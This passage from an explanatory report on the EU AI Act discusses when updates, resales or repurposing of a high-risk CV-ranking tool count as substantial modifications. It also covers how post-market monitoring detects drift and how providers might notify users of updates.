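"Foreseen" must mean more than predicted. Anyone can predict that the supplier will replace its language model, but nobody has assessed the replacement. A plan should count only if the assessor could judge from it that the changed system will still comply. It therefore has to specify what may change, within what limits, how the provider will test the result, and what happens if a test fails. For retraining, the company could write:

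Every three months, engineers retrain the scoring model on the latest twelve months of applications to Belgian office vacancies. The inputs, the type of model and the recruiter's screen stay the same. Before release, the engineers repeat the tests of accuracy, foreign diplomas and career breaks on CVs not used in training. The company releases a new version only if it meets the limits set in the original assessment. Someone outside the engineering team must sign off on each release, and the company can restore the previous version within a day.

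The company should check that its tests use enough pairs of CVs to support such a plan. The original career-break test only narrowly met its limit of 5 percentage points. If the true loss stays at the measured 2 points and the engineers again use 400 pairs each time, about four in ten retrained versions would fail by chance alone. With 1,600 pairs, fewer than one in a hundred would. A company that discovers this only after several failures will be tempted to relax the limit, which would take the retraining outside the plan.

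The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar instrument for medical software, the predetermined change control plan. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), using sources from 2021, describes the plan as having two parts. The "pre-specifications" list the changes the manufacturer expects to make, and the "algorithm change protocol" sets out the methods and controls that keep the device safe and effective during those changes. The manufacturer also monitors how the device performs in real use.

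The contents are similar to those of the Ghent company's plan, but the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising the device, whereas the Ghent company approves its own. The X-ray software maker's situation is closer to the American one, because a notified body examines its technical file. A provider without an outside reviewer has an incentive to make its plan as broad as possible, because changes covered by the plan do not require a new assessment. Schnurr calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice for providers. But a broader plan needs more evidence, and a market surveillance authority can reject a plan that has too little.

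### Six changes to the ranking tool

| Change | New assessment? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: the list now loads when a vacancy has more than 250 applicants | No | It restores behaviour the company assessed |
| Quarterly retraining that passes every test | No | The initial assessment covered the plan |
| New language model for reading CVs | Usually | The old test results don't apply to the new model |
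| Sale to employers in the Netherlands | Yes | The intended purpose covers only Belgium |
| Automatic rejection of applicants who score below 50 | Yes | The purpose and the recruiter's role both change |
| Removal of the screen that explains the scores | Yes | Recruiters lose a means of interpreting the output |

The **bug fix** is a simple case because it does not change the scores. If the engineers instead corrected a fault that made the tool skip the last page of some CVs, the scoring model would receive different text. They would have to repeat the accuracy tests before classifying the correction as maintenance.

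Schnurr discusses a case much like the **new language model**, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool, significantly affecting the tool's accuracy. He thinks the need for a new assessment depends on whether the initial one anticipated the update. The company could plan for a replacement that does the same task and returns the same fields, and repeat every test that depends on them. If the new model passed, the company could reasonably argue that it was a planned change. Because of the wording of Recital 128, a cautious provider would still carry out a new assessment, which would consist mostly of tests it has to run anyway.

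The greater risk is that the supplier changes the model without warning, as happened before the company's first assessment. A substantial modification could then occur without anyone at the company in Ghent deciding to make it. The supply agreement should require the supplier to announce changes and keep the assessed version available for a time.

Using the tool in the Netherlands requires a new assessment, because the intended purpose includes the context of use and the company limited that context to Belgium. Dutch diplomas also have different names and levels, which the Belgian test data don't cover. However, the tool already reads Dutch and would rank applicants for the same kinds of job, and Schnurr considers the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within a single listed use. The company can reuse its test of the lock on unopened CVs and concentrate on Dutch applications. It would not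 need a new assessment if it had included the Netherlands from the start, with suitable data.

A change from ranking applicants to rejecting them automatically may not be minor, even though both uses are in the same point of Annex III. Ferrario and Hatherley give a move from decision support to automated decisions as an example of a changed purpose. The company would need a different safeguard for suitable applicants with low scores, because no recruiter would read their CVs before they were rejected.

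A change to the **explanation screen** is the one a company is most likely to overlook. A designer could remove the screen to simplify the page without changing any accuracy figure. But Article 14 requires that recruiters be able to interpret the output, and the recruiters in the company's oversight test could see the screen. If the company replaces it with a better one, it should repeat that test to show that recruiters still catch enough errors.

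Systems released before the high-risk rules start have a separate test, under which only a significant change in design ends their grace period.

### When a deployer or reseller becomes the provider

Somebody other than the provider may make the change. The European Commission's *Article 25*, a page with the amended text, sets out three situations in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties:

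- **Rebranding:** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- **Substantial modification:** it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- **Repurposing:** it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that it becomes high-risk.

A software company in Liège that sells the Ghent tool under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it changes none of the code. The two companies may divide the duties differently by contract, but the reseller should make sure the Ghent company carries out the duties it has kept.

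The supermarket chain's position is less clear. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking external applicants, then feeds it attendance records and performance reviews to choose staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. He finds it harder to classify a retailer that only extends the tool to all its vacancies, as the chain does when it ranks cashiers.

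The repurposing rule doesn't cover using the tool for cashiers, because the tool was already high-risk. The substantial modification rule requires "a change to an AI system", and a shop manager who loads the wrong CVs doesn't change the software. The better view is that the manager has breached the instructions for use but has not made the chain a provider. The argument for treating the chain as the provider is much stronger if its IT department sets up a cashier profile with its own weights and cut-off. Adjustments that the Ghent company offered and assessed are part of the original system.

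Changes to general-purpose systems are difficult to judge because there is no initial assessment to compare them with. A firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on a licensed assistant is clearly a provider. Schnurr is unsure whether an employer is also one if its recruiters rank applicants themselves but use an office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. He fears that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. He also points out that the repurposing rule assumes somebody decided on the new use, but an agent may start a high-risk task by itself.

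Once somebody else becomes the provider, the original company stops being the provider of that specific system but has to help its successor. The Act already required cooperation in 2024. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council listed what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties in Article 16
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails
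- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The Ghent company would therefore have to tell the reseller about the tool's weakness with foreign diplomas and let the reseller run its own tests. Trade secrets remain protected, so the reseller can't simply demand the source code. Breaching this duty to cooperate now carries the same maximum fine as breaching most other duties.

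A company is exempt from the duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption can help the provider of an office assistant, but not the Ghent company, whose tool is high-risk from the start. Suppliers have a separate duty to reach a written agreement with the provider, and Schnurr notes that this duty has no such exemption. A model supplier that forbids high-risk use may therefore still have to help a customer that builds its model into a recruitment tool.

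The Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The Ghent company might learn of the chain's cashier profile only when an applicant complains, so its contracts should require customers to report changes. It can also check its monitoring data for signs of such changes.

### What monitoring can reveal

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data from deployers and other sources on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must use this data to check whether the systems still comply. In 2026 the legislature made the Commission's template for the monitoring plan voluntary, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. The monitoring therefore depends largely on what the provider chooses to measure.

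Drift from the intended purpose is the easiest kind to detect. If "cashier" appears in the titles of a fifth of the vacancies, customers are using the tool outside that purpose. The company then has to block those vacancies or gather the data for a new assessment that includes them.

Drift in accuracy is harder to detect because the company doesn't know which applicants were suitable. Engineers often compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. This can reveal that more applicants now have foreign diplomas, but not whether the tool ranks them correctly. Recruiters' decisions are a poor check because recruiters have usually seen the tool's score before deciding.

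The company can avoid this problem by using the random tenth of CVs that recruiters judge without seeing a score. Suppose 10,000 people apply in one quarter, and recruiters want to invite 100 of the 1,000 applicants whose scores are hidden. If the tool scored 82 of those 100 above its cut-off, its sensitivity is about 82% (95% confidence interval 73% to 88%), below the 90% stated in the instructions. That gives the company good reason to investigate, but it should have the CVs judged again, because one recruiter's opinion is a weaker standard than the agreed judgement used in the original test.

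The same data can reveal drift in **oversight**. The other 18 people recruiters wanted to invite came from a group of 730 low-ranked applicants whose scores were hidden. Suppose another 6,570 applicants ranked below the cut-off, but recruiters could see their scores and invited only 20 of them. If recruiters had invited them at the same rate as applicants with hidden scores, they would have invited about 160. The recruiters have evidently begun to follow the score, even if they still open every CV.

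None of these developments is a substantial modification, because the software has not changed. The company must still correct the tool if it no longer meets the requirements, and that correction may be a substantial modification. Retraining the tool as planned to restore its accuracy needs no new assessment, but adding a new source of data probably does.

Monitoring a single system can also miss faults that arise between systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold after the operation. A planned update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. The second now receives estimates that differ from those it was tested on and may raise the alarm too late, although nobody has modified it. The second program's provider can detect this only if the hospital or the other vendor reports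 the update.

### When a changed system is still the same system

After two years, the ranking tool may have been retrained eight times and have a new screen. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act contains an implicit answer to whether such a system is still the same one. On this reading, the conformity assessment sets a baseline, monitoring tracks the system from there, and a substantial modification ends its legal identity.

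Ferrario makes this more precise with a philosophical account of artefacts. An artefact's identity depends on its function and on what counts as working properly in its context, rather than on its parts. On this account, an AI system remains the same system if it keeps the same function, the same "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements it has to meet and how to measure them) and the same "trustworthiness level" (an overall grade calculated from the measurements).

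For the six changes, the account mostly gives the same results as the Act. Automatic rejection changes the function, and removing the explanation screen changes the profile. The bug fix changes nothing relevant. Whether the new language model requires a new assessment depends on the level, and the account works less well there. Ferrario wants a composite grade, like a car's safety rating, so that a temporary decline in one respect could be tolerable if the others remain high. Under the Act, a tool can't make up for misreading more foreign diplomas by being more robust. A composite grade may be a useful warning, but the company still needs a separate limit for each requirement.

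The account also counts a system as the same only if its level stays the same after a change. An update that raised the tool from the middle level to the top one would therefore produce a new system. The Blue Guide's test, which is based on new hazards and higher risks, gives a better result here, because requiring a reassessment after every marked improvement would discourage repairs.

Ferrario's other argument is more useful in practice. The Act has no test for whether two systems on the market at the same time count as the same system. If an authority finds that the Ghent tool misreads Moroccan diplomas, it has to decide whether the finding also applies to the version sold in Liège under another name. Ferrario proposes comparing the intended purposes, then the requirements and measurements, and finally the current results, and recording which evidence applies to both.

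If the reseller still sells last year's build, its current results may differ, so the Ghent company's latest tests don't show that the older build complies. But the reseller shouldn't be able to use that difference to ignore the fault. A fault in one system is reason enough to inspect the other, even though evidence of compliance should carry over only if the systems match on all three points.

### Updates whose effects users cannot see

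Even when a planned update doesn't require a new assessment, it can change the results people get. Ferrario and Hatherley call it "update opacity" when expert users can't explain why an updated system gives a different output for the same input. Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience an unreliable guide without their noticing.

Their example is software that advises doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After new firmware changes the hospitals' scanner images, the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly and every measurement stays within the assessed limits, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Suppose a doctor who doesn't know this misjudges a case four days later. The provider can show that the system complied and the hospital can show that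 it trained its staff, yet neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

Notifying users of every update would bury the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider measures the system at first release (*m*₀) and after each update (*m*ₜ), and tells users about the update if

distance(*m*₀, *m*ₜ) > *ε*,

where *ε* is a limit the provider sets well inside the range that needs no new assessment. Doctors would see a short notice on their screen, while managers and auditors would get fuller records.

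The rule depends heavily on what the provider measures. Suppose the Ghent company runs 100 old vacancies through its tool before and after retraining. Sensitivity stays at 90%, but 180 of the 1,000 top-ten places go to different applicants. If the company measures only accuracy, the distance is zero and recruiters are not told about the change. A recruiter who has learned that the tool undervalues customer service experience may then keep compensating for a fault that no longer exists. The company should therefore also count changed places and break them down by type of vacancy and applicant.

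Comparing each update with the first release can also leave users unaware of a change. If the company withdraws a faulty update after a year and restores the original model, the distance falls to zero and the rule requires no notice, although recruiters have spent a year getting used to the updated model. It would be better to compare each update with the version users were last told about when deciding whether to notify them, and to use the comparison with the assessed version to decide whether a new assessment is due.

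Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future research to test whether such notices improve people's decisions. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since professionals followed a biased model as often as a fair one despite a clear warning. The Ghent company could test this by planting errors typical of the new version and comparing how many of them recruiters catch with and without the notice.
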